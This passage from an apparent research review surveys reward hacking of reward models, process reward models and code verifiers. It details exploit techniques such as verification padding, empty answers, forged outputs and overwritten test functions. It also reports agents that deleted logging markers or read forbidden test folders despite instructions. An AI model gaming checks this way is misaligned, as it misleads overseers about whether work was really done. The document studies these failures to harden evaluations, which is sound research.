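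For exploit search, the main limitation is that Oved and colleagues measured the best score, not the number of different exploits. The two can behave differently. In Liu and colleagues' patching experiment, loopholes kept accumulating after the best scores had levelled off. The result therefore shows that a fair test should give sampling several times as many attempts as evolution, but not that sampling finds as many exploits. Munshi and colleagues gave MAP-Elites and its rivals equal numbers of queries for attacking language models, but equal numbers of queries don't necessarily cost the same.

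In only 3 of 120 scheduling runs, the top-scoring program was an exploit that skipped most of the transactions. At that rate, a team that made ten runs would miss it more than three-quarters of the time. On PRISM, programs that answered as few as 2 percent of requests scored highest in 22 of 120 runs. None of the 118 best scheduling programs written by Gemini skipped transactions, which is another reason to vary the model as well as the seed.

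Once a run had found an exploit, it could produce many copies of it. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. Their code differed, so a descriptor based on program text might have counted them as different finds. Oved and colleagues don't say how many exploits turned up among the independent samples, which would have been the most useful comparison for someone seeking many different exploits.

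### A check that the search cannot optimize against

Hiding the checking code helps, but it isn't enough. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the researchers tried to evolve a coding agent that would stop falsely claiming to have used tools. They detected false claims by looking for special markers in the agent's logs. One agent removed the code that logged the markers, although its instructions said not to change them, and scored highly without solving the problem. Such exploits were more frequent when agents could read the checking functions, but this one appeared even though the functions were hidden. The search still used the functions' scores to judge which agents had improved.

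A filter that only accepts or rejects candidates has the same weakness. Ofria's digital organisms got past one by not copying themselves during the test. Vesper's checking agent decides which programs can have offspring, so a program it wrongly accepts can pass on whatever misled it. The agent is useful for steering the search, but its verdicts are weaker evidence about the final results.

A candidate should therefore count as an exploit only after it passes a check whose results played no part in the search. Samvelyan and colleagues used such a check in the published version of Rainbow Teaming. Llama 2 chose between prompts, and Llama Guard's scores influenced which cells the search worked on. GPT-4 judged only the finished archives, so its figures are more convincing. Labels need an independent check too. Pourcel and colleagues compared the variety of their puzzles using several sets of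 embeddings that had not guided the search.

The check also has to use different information from the scorer. On Cloudcast, some programs reported false prices for sending data, and the scorer calculated the cost from those prices. Rerunning such a program gave the same wrong score. Oved and colleagues caught the error only by comparing the reported prices with those in the network the task supplied.

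A check can lose its independence if the team keeps using it to repair the search. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve for safety research and found that it exploited a measure that counted a missing reply as a success. They recommend starting with a short run, comparing the optimized score with measures the search does not optimize, and fixing the cause of any gap before a longer run. This is a good way to find faults, but each repair adapts the set-up to those other measures. A team that repeats this many times should reserve at least one check for the final list of exploits.

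## Mapping the exploits of reward models, 2025–2026

A reward model is a model trained to supply the reward, usually on pairs of replies in which people have marked the one they prefer. Features that often accompany a good reply, such as length, can then raise the score on their own. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), despite earlier work on correcting them.

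Developers tend to correct such biases one at a time, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Bias Substitution* how this can go wrong. They trained a small Llama model against a leading reward model and, in some runs, subtracted points for every token it wrote. They made four runs at each of two penalty strengths and four with no penalty.

| Average result | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
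|---|---|---|
| Length of reply | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty made replies shorter, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But the model became more confident and less accurate when it had to answer in its own words. Neither change appeared in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused them. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because optimization moves from the corrected bias to a related one. Hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it. Shorter replies also leave less room to work out an answer, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

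They also re-tested a published correction for length bias, which had reduced the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on a standard set of prompts. Among replies to the same prompt, however, the four most advanced reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction. In three of them, this bias was stronger than their original bias towards longer ones.

Developers normally test a correction on a fixed set of replies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias or removed something useful, even if the score uses the true quality of every reply. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same, and changes only the language model at the start of training. The test scores are then identical, but the trained models have different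 faults.

They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward model and measuring several other features of the resulting replies. They surveyed 30 published works on corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Even their test covers only the features someone has chosen to measure.

A map of a reward model's exploits could supply that list of features. Here it would probably have included overconfidence, which Fein and colleagues had found in reward models without a length penalty. Krcah's falling pole was harder to foresee because it scored well only after the patch.

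### Following the reward model word by word

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide the search for its own failures. To find bad replies with high scores, their method works as follows:

1. Train a language model to write bad replies, using preference data with the labels swapped.
2. Give it a prompt and list its five most probable next tokens.
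3. Add each token to the unfinished reply, score the results with the reward model, and keep the token with the highest reward. An adjustment for the token's probability is meant to keep the text readable.
4. Repeat until the reply is complete. It counts as a failure if the reward model prefers it to the good reply for that prompt.

The method can also find good replies with low scores by starting from a well-behaved model and choosing the tokens with the lowest reward. In one example, a refusal written in erratic capitals to help with a cyberattack scored −1.21, while a reply describing how to carry out the attack scored 2.08.

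Pathmanathan and Huang compared their search with random rewrites and with prompts that asked a language model to change particular attributes of a reply. Their search was better at finding good replies with low scores. But the simpler methods could also find exploits, which are bad replies with high scores, and their search missed many of these. It found more of them when it considered ten or more tokens at each step, but the text was less readable.

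This search keeps no archive and treats each prompt separately, so nothing steers it away from exploits it has already found, and a thousand failures could share one cause. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the method finds failures but doesn't explain them, and that it can't generate every possible failure.

The examples still helped repair the reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang generated failures from 5 percent of the training pairs, added them to the data and retrained the model from scratch. The new model performed better on average across padded, repetitive, misspelled and oddly capitalized text, although it did slightly worse on the oddly capitalized text. Its accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on another.

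### A grid of edits that make correct solutions wrong

A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution. Developers use these models to rank solutions and train other models, so they need a rule for combining the step scores into one number, such as taking the mean or the minimum.

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) used MAP-Elites to search for exploits of these models. They started with correct solutions to school mathematics problems and counted an edit as an exploit if it made the final answer wrong and raised the solution's score. They called the rise in score the gain.

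Their grid had five kinds of edit and five magnitudes, making 25 cells.

| Kind of edit | What it does | What a larger magnitude adds |
|---|---|---|
| Confident conclusion | Replaces the answer and adds an unjustified, confident ending | A longer ending |
| Verification padding | Adds plausible checking steps around a wrong answer | More steps |
| Authoritative wrapper | Surrounds a wrong answer with formal, certain language | More of this language |
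| Nearby overwrite | Changes the final number to a nearby one | A larger numerical error |
| Repeated assertion | States the wrong answer several times | More repetitions |

For each solution, the search tried one edit of each kind and then 40 mutations. Each mutation either changed the kind of a stored edit or moved its magnitude by one level. Shihab and Afrin then combined the results from all the problems and kept the largest gain in each cell.

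A program compared every final answer with the known correct one, so the archive couldn't fill with entries that had only fooled a judge, as happened in the first version of Rainbow Teaming. The program didn't check whether the inserted steps were sensible or even fluent.

### How padding raises the score

Shihab and Afrin searched two process reward models for exploits. Their main target was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which they tested on school math problems (GSM8K) and harder ones (MATH-500). The other was a Llama 3.1-based model from the RLHFlow project.

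| Model and problems | Exploits with mean scoring | Exploits with minimum scoring | Largest gain with mean scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 44 | 1 | 0.294 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 41 | 19 | 0.232 |
| RLHFlow, GSM8K | 645 | 675 | 0.005 |

Most of the best edits to Qwen's GSM8K solutions used verification padding. A little arithmetic explains why this works with the mean. Suppose a solution has *k* steps with an average score of *r*, and an edit adds *m* steps with an average score of *u*. The step scores now add up to *kr* + *mu*, so the new mean is

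(*kr* + *mu*) / (*k* + *m*)

Subtracting the old mean, *r*, gives the change:

*m* / (*k* + *m*) × (*u* − *r*)

Adding four steps that average 0.9 to four that average 0.6 raises the mean from 0.6 to 0.75. The minimum can't rise, because the original lowest-scoring step is still there.

An exploit also has to make the answer wrong, which may lower the score of an existing step. Suppose the wrong answer reduces one of the four original scores from 0.6 to 0.2. Adding one step at 0.9 gives a mean of 0.58, just below the original 0.60. Adding four such steps gives 0.70, so the wrong solution scores 0.10 higher than the correct one.

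Shihab and Afrin ran a control with five simpler edits to test whether the padding had to be deceptive. One added empty filler, one restated the goal, and the other three changed a number in the working, removed a step or swapped the numbers in a calculation. Every edit also added 2 to the last number in the solution to make the final answer wrong. With mean scoring, the search found 47 exploits, all from the two kinds of padding. Neutral filler was therefore enough without the false claims of verification used in the main experiment.

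The 44 exploits in the main experiment filled ten cells, but these cells do not correspond to ten separate loopholes. One kind of edit can fill at most five cells, so at least two kinds must have worked. Several kinds add text, though, so they may work partly by adding length.

The weakness was also partly known in advance. *EST-PRM* (2026), an earlier study by Shihab, Afrin and two colleagues, tested process reward models with a few fixed edits that left the answer unchanged. The same Qwen model's scores were more sensitive to added steps than to reordered steps or confident wording. Shihab and Afrin started the new search from those edits. In November, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) described padding attacks as "already folklore".

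### Many exploits can add up to very little

None of the RLHFlow model's exploits raised the score by more than 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shihab and Afrin would have found none if they had required a gain of at least 0.01. Judged by exploit counts and coverage alone, however, this model would look by far the worse of the two, because it had more than 600 exploits under either scoring rule and they filled all 25 cells.

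The same adjustment has a smaller effect on Qwen. With mean scoring, the search found an exploit on about 17 percent of the 107 GSM8K problems it attacked. Few of these exploits were serious: the gain exceeded 0.01 on 15 percent of the problems, but exceeded 0.2 on only about 3 percent. On MATH-500, scoring by the minimum instead of the mean reduced the largest gain from 0.232 to 0.020 but did not remove the exploits.

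All of the Qwen exploits also raised the RLHFlow model's score, and 93 percent of the RLHFlow exploits raised Qwen's. This suggests that the edits aren't specific to one model, but the test counted any increase, however small.

Shihab and Afrin also tried to search a model called Skywork-o1, but their program could not read the model's scores and returned zero for every solution. The search found no exploits, and they rightly excluded the result. Because a failed measurement can make a reward model look free of exploits, any team that finds none should confirm that its program gives different scores to solutions known to be good and bad.

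### An empty answer with a perfect score

Minimum scoring suits the Qwen model better than mean scoring does. According to *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), the model was trained to locate the first error in a solution, so the paper uses its lowest step score as the reward. The main result of Shihab and Afrin's search is therefore about mean scoring, which fits the model's training less well. But minimum scoring has its own loophole, which ordinary reinforcement learning found.

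Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on problems from a mathematics competition, using only the Qwen model's score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which got a perfect score because it was the answer's only step and contained no error.

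This exploit lies outside Shihab and Afrin's grid, because all their edits start from a full solution and none reduces it to an introduction. Their rules would have excluded it anyway, since they treated an edit as a failed attempt if their program couldn't find a final answer in the result. That rule protected the search from misread answers, but it also excluded exploits that leave out the final answer.

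Tiwari and colleagues had also tried a more specialized search, which used gradients to choose up to 100 tokens to insert before a flawed solution. It didn't raise the Qwen model's reward above its starting value. They suggest that improving one step's score lowered another's, so the minimum score didn't rise. Reinforcement learning avoided this problem by leaving out the other steps.

The same kind of training led to a different exploit when the reward came from a small Skywork model that estimates the chance of eventual success. The trained model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. On a later set of problems, rewording its solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43 percent of the gain in reward, which means that much of the gain came from style.

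### What coverage can and can't guarantee

Shihab and Afrin distinguish three kinds of coverage:

- Visitation coverage is the share of cells in which the search has scored at least one valid candidate.
- Exploit coverage is the share in which it has found a confirmed exploit.
- Robustness coverage is the share in which, after a repair, someone has established an upper limit on the gain from any possible exploit.

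Only robustness coverage supports a guarantee. If a search visits a cell and finds nothing, a better edit may still exist there. A repair that blocks the stored exploit may leave others in the same cell.

Even with a valid limit for most cells, the worst remaining exploit can be as bad as ever. Define the severity of a cell as the largest possible gain from any exploit in it. Suppose a repair covers a fraction ρ of the cells and leaves none of them with a severity above ε. In the other cells, the highest severity before the repair was *U*, and the repair raised severity by at most ζ. Then

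average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)(*U* + ζ)

Suppose a team repairs 24 of 25 cells to a severity of 0.02, and the last cell still has an exploit with a severity of 0.294. If the repair has no side effects, the average severity is at most 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.294, or about 0.03. But an optimizer searches for the largest gain, which is still 0.294.

Shihab and Afrin use a similar example to prove that no formula based on the covered fraction alone can do better. If every cell starts with the same severity and the team repairs all but one, the maximum severity stays the same. The term ζ accounts for repairs that make other exploits worse, as the length penalty did with overconfidence. They did not measure a limit on ζ for the real models.

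They illustrated the problem on a simulated grid of 576 cells with known severities, the highest of which was 1. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and several times during the search they set every cell it had found to a severity of 0.017 to simulate a successful repair.

| Evaluations | Cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 |
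| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 |

At 96 percent coverage, the worst remaining cell had a severity of 0.616, whereas it would have been about 0.06 if severity fell in proportion to coverage. The simulation is also weak evidence for using MAP-Elites, since checking each cell once would have taken only 576 evaluations.

A guarantee about the worst exploit needs a measure of distance between possible attacks. Let *r* be the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest one that the team has tested, and let *L* be the fastest rate at which the gain can change with distance. If none of the tested attacks gains more than ε, then

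worst possible gain ≤ ε + *L* × *r*

With ε = 0.02, *L* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, no attack could gain more than 0.07. To use the formula, a team needs a distance that accounts for both the problem and the full wording of the edit, and proven upper limits on *L* and *r*. Such limits are hard to obtain for text, where a small change in wording may change the score sharply.

Shihab and Afrin applied the formula to rough numbers from the Qwen archive. They measured the distance between cells by counting 1 for a different kind of edit and a quarter for each level of difference in magnitude. The largest rate of change they observed was 0.46. Testing either the top 5 or the top 20 cells gave a limit of 0.48, because at least one kind of edit was still missing and its cells were a distance of 1 away. Testing all 25 reduced the limit to 0.02. They do not treat this as a real guarantee, since the true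 rate of change may be higher and two edits in the same cell can differ greatly.

### Random search filled more cells

Shihab and Afrin gave three simpler methods the same 45 evaluations per problem. They report these results plainly, although they count against MAP-Elites.

| Method | Cells with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Random edits | 48% |
| Trying every cell | 48% |
| MAP-Elites | 40% |
| Single-objective search | 12% |

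With 25 cells and 45 evaluations, a program can try every cell and have 20 evaluations left. MAP-Elites uses some of its evaluations on cells it has already filled. Methods like it are more likely to help when there are too many possibilities to list, or when good candidates can only be reached through other candidates.

Variety did matter, however. Shihab and Afrin also compared the best gain each method found on 54 of the problems. The average was 0.024 for trying every cell, 0.022 for random edits and 0.021 for MAP-Elites, but only 0.009 for single-objective search. Because single-objective search optimized only for gain, it may often have settled on a kind of edit that didn't work for the problem. Random edits avoided this without an archive.

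An archive that sorts attacks by type is still easier to read than an unsorted list. Shihab and Afrin claim only this benefit for quality-diversity search, but a team could get the same benefit from random search by sorting its results into the same grid.

### Repairing the model

Shihab and Afrin's first repair appeared to remove almost all the exploits. They briefly retrained the Qwen model to give the archived exploits lower scores, then ran a new search. The search found one exploit on GSM8K, down from 44, with a gain of only 0.0012, and none on MATH-500, down from 41.

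They then ran a stricter test, with the measures of success fixed in advance. They took 20 exploits from 53 of the problems and retrained the model to score each one below the correct solution, while keeping its scores on ordinary solutions close to their original values. They made three such repairs and ran new searches on the other 54 problems before and after each one.

The share of problems with an exploit fell from 14.8 percent to between 3.7 and 7.4 percent. The largest gain from an exploit fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, still more than half its earlier size. The two experiments used different training objectives and tests, and it is unclear which difference explains the weaker result.

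Training on the archive was no better than training on other attacks. Shihab and Afrin repeated the repair with exploits from the random search, from trying every cell and from a set of only the strongest attacks. Each set had only 13 exploits, compared with 20 from the archive, but in each case exploits remained on 3.7 percent of the problems, the same as in the best of the three archive repairs. Training on ordinary solutions alone had no effect. Any collection of working exploits was apparently enough, perhaps because the model learned the same thing from all of them. All 20 exploits from the archive, for example, used verification padding.

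The repaired models were better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones, but their scores became less accurate as probabilities because they rose for both good and bad solutions. The experiment also couldn't show whether the repair would work against other kinds of edit, because the new wording Shihab and Afrin tried produced exploits on only 3.7 percent of the problems even before the repair, leaving little to improve.

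They did not test how well a language model solved problems after using the repaired reward model. Their new searches are a tougher test than a fixed set of replies, but cover only the same 25 cells. Optimization could have led to an exploit outside the grid, such as the empty answer.

### Exploits described in words

A search can use descriptions of exploits instead of a fixed grid. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) evolved short descriptions, such as "triple spaces between words", to find biases in Skywork-V2-8B, which was then at the top of a leading reward model benchmark.

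A language model looks at replies and their rewards and suggests features that might raise the score. The program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. To test a feature, another model rewrites replies with and without it, changing as little else as possible. The search looks for features that raise the reward model's score but lower the rating from a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It keeps the features with the best combinations of these two measures, asks a language model for variations, and repeats the process.

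The descent of the triple-space exploit shows why it can help to keep candidates that score badly:

| Round | Description | Average change in reward | How often the judge preferred the altered reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

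The line of descriptions began by chance, with a typing error in one of the sampled replies. The first two descriptions lowered the reward, and probably survived because the judge rated them so poorly. A search that selected only for higher reward would probably have dropped them and might never have reached the exploit.

Ten of the 17 candidate biases in the final list passed statistical tests on new prompts. In a related check, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy asked about events that never happened and added false but plausible details to the replies. This raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although the judge chose the altered replies only 16 percent of the time. The researchers used the same judge to guide the search and confirm the results, so the confirmation is not fully independent, but they also removed by hand any candidates that people would not object to.

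They also compared three ways of dividing the same number of suggestions. Five rounds of evolution worked best, followed by three rounds and then a single large batch. This is some evidence that evolution helps when nobody can list the possibilities in advance, unlike in Shihab and Afrin's small grid. But they ran each version only once, and only six of their 20 topics produced any confirmed biases in the comparison. They did not test whether grouping similar suggestions contributed to the result.

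*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to propose such features directly from a pair of replies. A proposal passes if adding the feature to the lower-scoring reply raises its reward and removing it from the higher-scoring one lowers its reward. The model learned from both proposals that passed and proposals that failed. Across three reward models, between 38 and 48 percent of the trained model's proposals passed both tests, compared with 35 to 38 percent for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. Because more than half still failed at least one test, a team would have to test each proposal before acting on it.

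A confirmed bias may also be harmless in practice. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy note that a language model trained against the reward model may never learn some of the biases they found, because the text involved is so unlike what it normally writes.

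## Exploits of automatic verifiers, and which ones training finds, 2026

A verifier is an automatic check, such as a test suite, of whether a task was done. Verifiers supply the reward when developers train language models to write code or operate a computer through a text terminal. Because verifiers are usually ordinary code, their loopholes differ from those of learned reward models. A model might get past a verifier by forging a file or replacing a program, but not by wording its answer confidently.

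Most verifiers return only a pass or a fail, so MAP-Elites has no partial scores to build on. Language-model agents depend less on the score, because they can read the task, guess what the verifier checks and test that guess. This is probably why researchers in 2026 looked for exploits of verifiers mainly by repeatedly telling agents to cheat.

### Thousands of attempts to cheat

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of terminal work. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass each task's verifier without solving the task. The agents could not see the verifier's code. A judge model then read the 4,848 attempts that passed and classified 3,632 as exploits. These came from 409 of the 1,860 environments (22 percent), where an environment is a task together with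 its simulated computer and its verifier. In Terminal Bench 2.0, which developers widely use to compare leading models, 47 of the 89 environments had at least one exploit.

Two earlier papers by overlapping teams give the same number of exploit runs but fewer environments. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, April 2026) counts 331 environments, 14 of them in Terminal Bench 2.0. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) counts 323, with 13 in Terminal Bench 2.0. The runs appear to be the same, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers assigned them to environments. The share of Terminal Bench 2.0 environments that these three models exploited is therefore uncertain, between 15 and 53 percent.

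Newer models find exploits in more tasks. Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 attack 102 Terminal Bench tasks three times each, and at least one attempt succeeded on 87 percent of the tasks.

The audit by Bercovich and colleagues got its variety from using several models and several versions of the prompt. The researchers made more than 40,000 attempts this way, then attacked the 395 most promising tasks again. Unlike a quality-diversity search, the audit had no descriptor grid to steer new attempts away from the kinds of exploit already found. The researchers sorted the exploit runs into 11 categories only afterwards, so the categories could include tricks that nobody had expected.

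About 62 percent of the exploit runs produced solutions that pass the tests but contain no real logic, while only 2 percent weakened a security setting. Each run belongs to 1.8 categories on average, so the category counts don't show how many separate loopholes the agents found.

### Several exploits for one task

One task in the audit requires the agent to set up a virtual display that offers three screen resolutions. Agents found three ways to pass without doing so. They installed empty packages with the right names, started a dummy process that looked like the display software, or replaced the program that reports the resolutions with one that prints the expected answer. Checking that the reporting program is genuine would stop only the last exploit. Zeng and colleagues say that many tasks have several distinct exploits, but don't count them.

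In a longer example, the task was to fix a fault in the astronomy software Astropy. An attacker first passed by submitting its own altered tests, so the verifier was changed to run protected tests instead. The attacker then disabled the function that compared the program's results with the right answers. When the verifier was given its own comparison function, the attacker overwrote that too. Later attacks involved making up answers for the test cases, skipping tests or ending the test run early.

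Some of these tricks, such as ending the run early, would probably have worked from the start, but the attacker had easier ones. A search that withholds the reward for known exploits, as RAID does in ice hockey, might have found these harder tricks before anyone repaired the verifier. It could not have found a way to overwrite the new comparison function, because that function did not exist until the repair.

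### Attack, repair and attack again

Zhong and colleagues automated this cycle with three language-model agents, in what they call a hacker-fixer loop:

1. The hacker tries to pass the verifier without solving the task. It has three attempts, and later attempts can learn from the earlier failures.
2. The fixer changes the verifier to reject the exploit.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If the changed verifier rejects its solution, the loop discards the repair.

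The loop stops when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds. Zhong and colleagues ran it with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and then had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro attack the repaired verifiers. On KernelBench, where the task is to write faster programs for graphics chips, the stronger model's success rate fell from 76 percent to zero. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, it fell from 39 to 17 percent. Attacks based on published exploits still succeeded 39 percent of the time on those tasks, down from 50 percent.

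The KernelBench result needed a correction. To save money, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference solution, which did not use the standard method for submitting such programs. The fixer blocked that method along with the exploits, so the final verifier rejected every honest attempt by the two strongest models. The researchers then had the fixer relax two of the defences, after which the verifier accepted the honest solutions and still blocked the attacks.

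In the main KernelBench run, the hacker could read the verifier's code, and repairs made for one task were shared with the others. The hacker was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds. Without code access or shared repairs, the loop stopped finding exploits after two rounds and labelled the verifier robust, but 52 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks based on known exploits still worked against it.

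One exploit slowed down the reference program that submissions are timed against, which produced a reported speed-up of nearly 94,000 times. Hackers that could read the code succeeded with it twice. None of 49 attempts without the code found it, which suggests that each such attempt had less than about a 6 percent chance of doing so. More attempts might eventually have found it.

### The October version

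Zeng and colleagues added a step before the loop, moving each verifier to a separate sandbox and copying in only the files the agent was supposed to produce. This stopped the agent from replacing the programs that the verifier runs. They then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair with GPT-5.6 Luna. The loop accepted a repair only if a reviewing model approved it, known good solutions still passed, and a fresh solver could complete the task.

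The table shows how often single attempts by Claude Opus 5 succeeded on the 102 Terminal Bench tasks. An attack counted only if it earned the full reward and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged it to be an exploit.

| State of the verifiers | Attack without help | Attack with known exploits described | Attack with the verifier's code | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
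| After separation | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After the loop | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separation stopped most of the known exploits, and the loop reduced all three kinds of attack further while accepting nearly as many honest solutions. But an attacker that could read the code still beat 72 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Agents in training usually can't read the code, so the first column is closer to what they would achieve.

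Zeng and colleagues also tested collecting exploits first and then repairing each verifier once, which is how a team would use a map of exploits. For each task, they gathered up to 15 successful attacks from at most 45 attempts, then gave them all to the fixer. With the usual checks on repairs, attacks made with access to the code still succeeded 83 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent after the loop. Dropping the checks lowered this to 73 percent, but the verifiers then rejected honest solutions more often.

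This is evidence for repairing after every exploit, but it is not a fair test of diversity search. The loop made many more repairs, so it cost about $1.45 per task, compared with $0.24 for the single repair. The 15 collected attacks also came from repeatedly attacking an unchanged verifier, so they could all have used the same loophole. A more varied collection might have led to a better repair.

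### Running the exploit beside the correct solution

These studies rely on judge models to distinguish exploits from legitimate solutions. Zhong and colleagues also checked by hand the first 49 environments with a reported exploit and found no mistakes. That makes a high error rate unlikely, although the 49 were not a random sample.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), first published in June and extended in November, used a stricter method. It took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, each with a reference fix. For these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the fault. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference fix on extra inputs, and counted the patch as an exploit only if the two behaved differently.

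Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them it passed only with the correct fix, which left 11 tasks (22.4 percent) with an exploit. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, an average of 57.8 percent. Together, the three runs found exploits for 35 tasks, so repeating the attack was worthwhile.

The comparison with the reference fix mattered most when the attacker had not seen part of that fix. In that case, 31 percent of the test-passing patches that Sonnet 5.5 offered as exploits were the reference fix. For a small fault, repairing it may be the shortest way to pass the tests.

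A patch that behaves differently can still be correct, since a fault can have more than one valid fix. If Rajan had counted only differences on cases that the fault report describes, the rates would have been 8.2 percent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 percent for Sonnet 5.5. Running the code is also a better way to check repairs than using a judge model. In one experiment, a judge model classified the loopholes in seven of eight tasks as closed by new tests, but running the exploits confirmed this for only one task.

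Rajan also compared two kinds of search for exploits on a set of scientific tasks. An agent told to cheat had an hour for each of 61 tasks and failed to cheat on any of them. Rajan then damaged the correct outputs for 40 tasks using simple rules, such as scaling the numbers, adding noise or deleting values. Five verifiers accepted clearly wrong outputs, including four that the agent had attacked without success. A different kind of search, even a much simpler one, can therefore find loopholes that the first one missed.

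### Planting loopholes to measure what a search misses

Nobody knows what share of the loopholes these audits found, because the total is unknown. A team can estimate a search's share by planting loopholes in advance. If the team plants ten and the search finds seven, the search has found 70 percent of the planted loopholes, and probably a similar share of others that are equally hard to find.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) adds a folder to each of 89 terminal tasks that holds the reference solution and the tests, with a note explaining what the files are for. A monitor records any access to these files, so no judge has to decide whether an exploit took place. The monitor detects only the planted exploits, so an agent that cheats in another way counts as honest.

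Roth and colleagues used the environments to measure how often agents cheat without being asked to. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7 percent. A general instruction to avoid any vulnerability lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.9 percent, but Gemini's rose to 59.8 percent. When the prompt named the folder and forbade reading it, GPT-5.6 Sol never read it, while Gemini still did in 16.3 percent of its runs.

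These rates describe the agents' behaviour, not how well a search works. No one appears to have scored a diversity method against loopholes planted in a verifier. The closest test is Shihab and Afrin's run of MAP-Elites on a simulated grid. They knew the severity of every cell in advance, but the grid contained only numbers, not real exploits. Nilsen's two grid worlds had real loopholes, but the tomato exploit was so easy to find that it could not separate good searches from bad ones.

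The terminal environments would also need more variety before they could be used to compare search methods. Both planted loopholes are in the same folder. GPT-5.6 Sol had read the tests in all 49 runs in which it used either loophole, so the second one added almost no information. A better set would include several kinds of loophole, some easy to find and some reachable only through an unusual sequence of steps. Researchers could then compare what ordinary repeated attack and a diversity search find on the same budget.

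### From possible exploits to rewarded ones

Agents that are told to cheat find exploits that ordinary training may never reach. Rajan examined the solutions that developers had used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Each was included in the training data because it passed its task's tests. Of 873 that differed from the reference fix, 169 behaved differently on a case in the bug report, and a reviewing model judged 60 of these, or 6.9 percent of the 873, to be wrong. With other models as reviewers, the figure ranged from 6.4 to 10.5 percent. Some of the wrong solutions checked for the exact values in the tests, and others were simply incomplete.

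Wrong solutions were rarer on the public leaderboard of DeepSWE, another software benchmark. Agents told to cheat succeeded on 9 of its 112 tasks, but Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong solutions among 1,344 that had passed. A long list of exploits from an attacking agent can therefore overstate how often a verifier will reward bad work. Both figures are lower bounds.

### Predicting the first exploit

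In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested what determines which known flaw a model learns to exploit. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a judge model as the only source of reward. They studied 14 kinds of answer that contain no mathematics but that some judges accept, such as a lone punctuation mark, a bare claim to be correct, or an opening phrase with nothing after it.

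A pattern can spread only if the model sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded answers of one pattern is

exposure = 256 × (share of answers that use the pattern) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

A pattern that appears in 4 percent of answers and fools the judge half the time has an exposure of 5.1. One that appears in 0.3 percent of answers and fools the judge 90 percent of the time has an exposure of 0.7, even though it is the more reliable exploit. This fits the earlier analysis of reinforcement learning, in which how strongly training reinforces an outcome depends on how often the learner already picks it.

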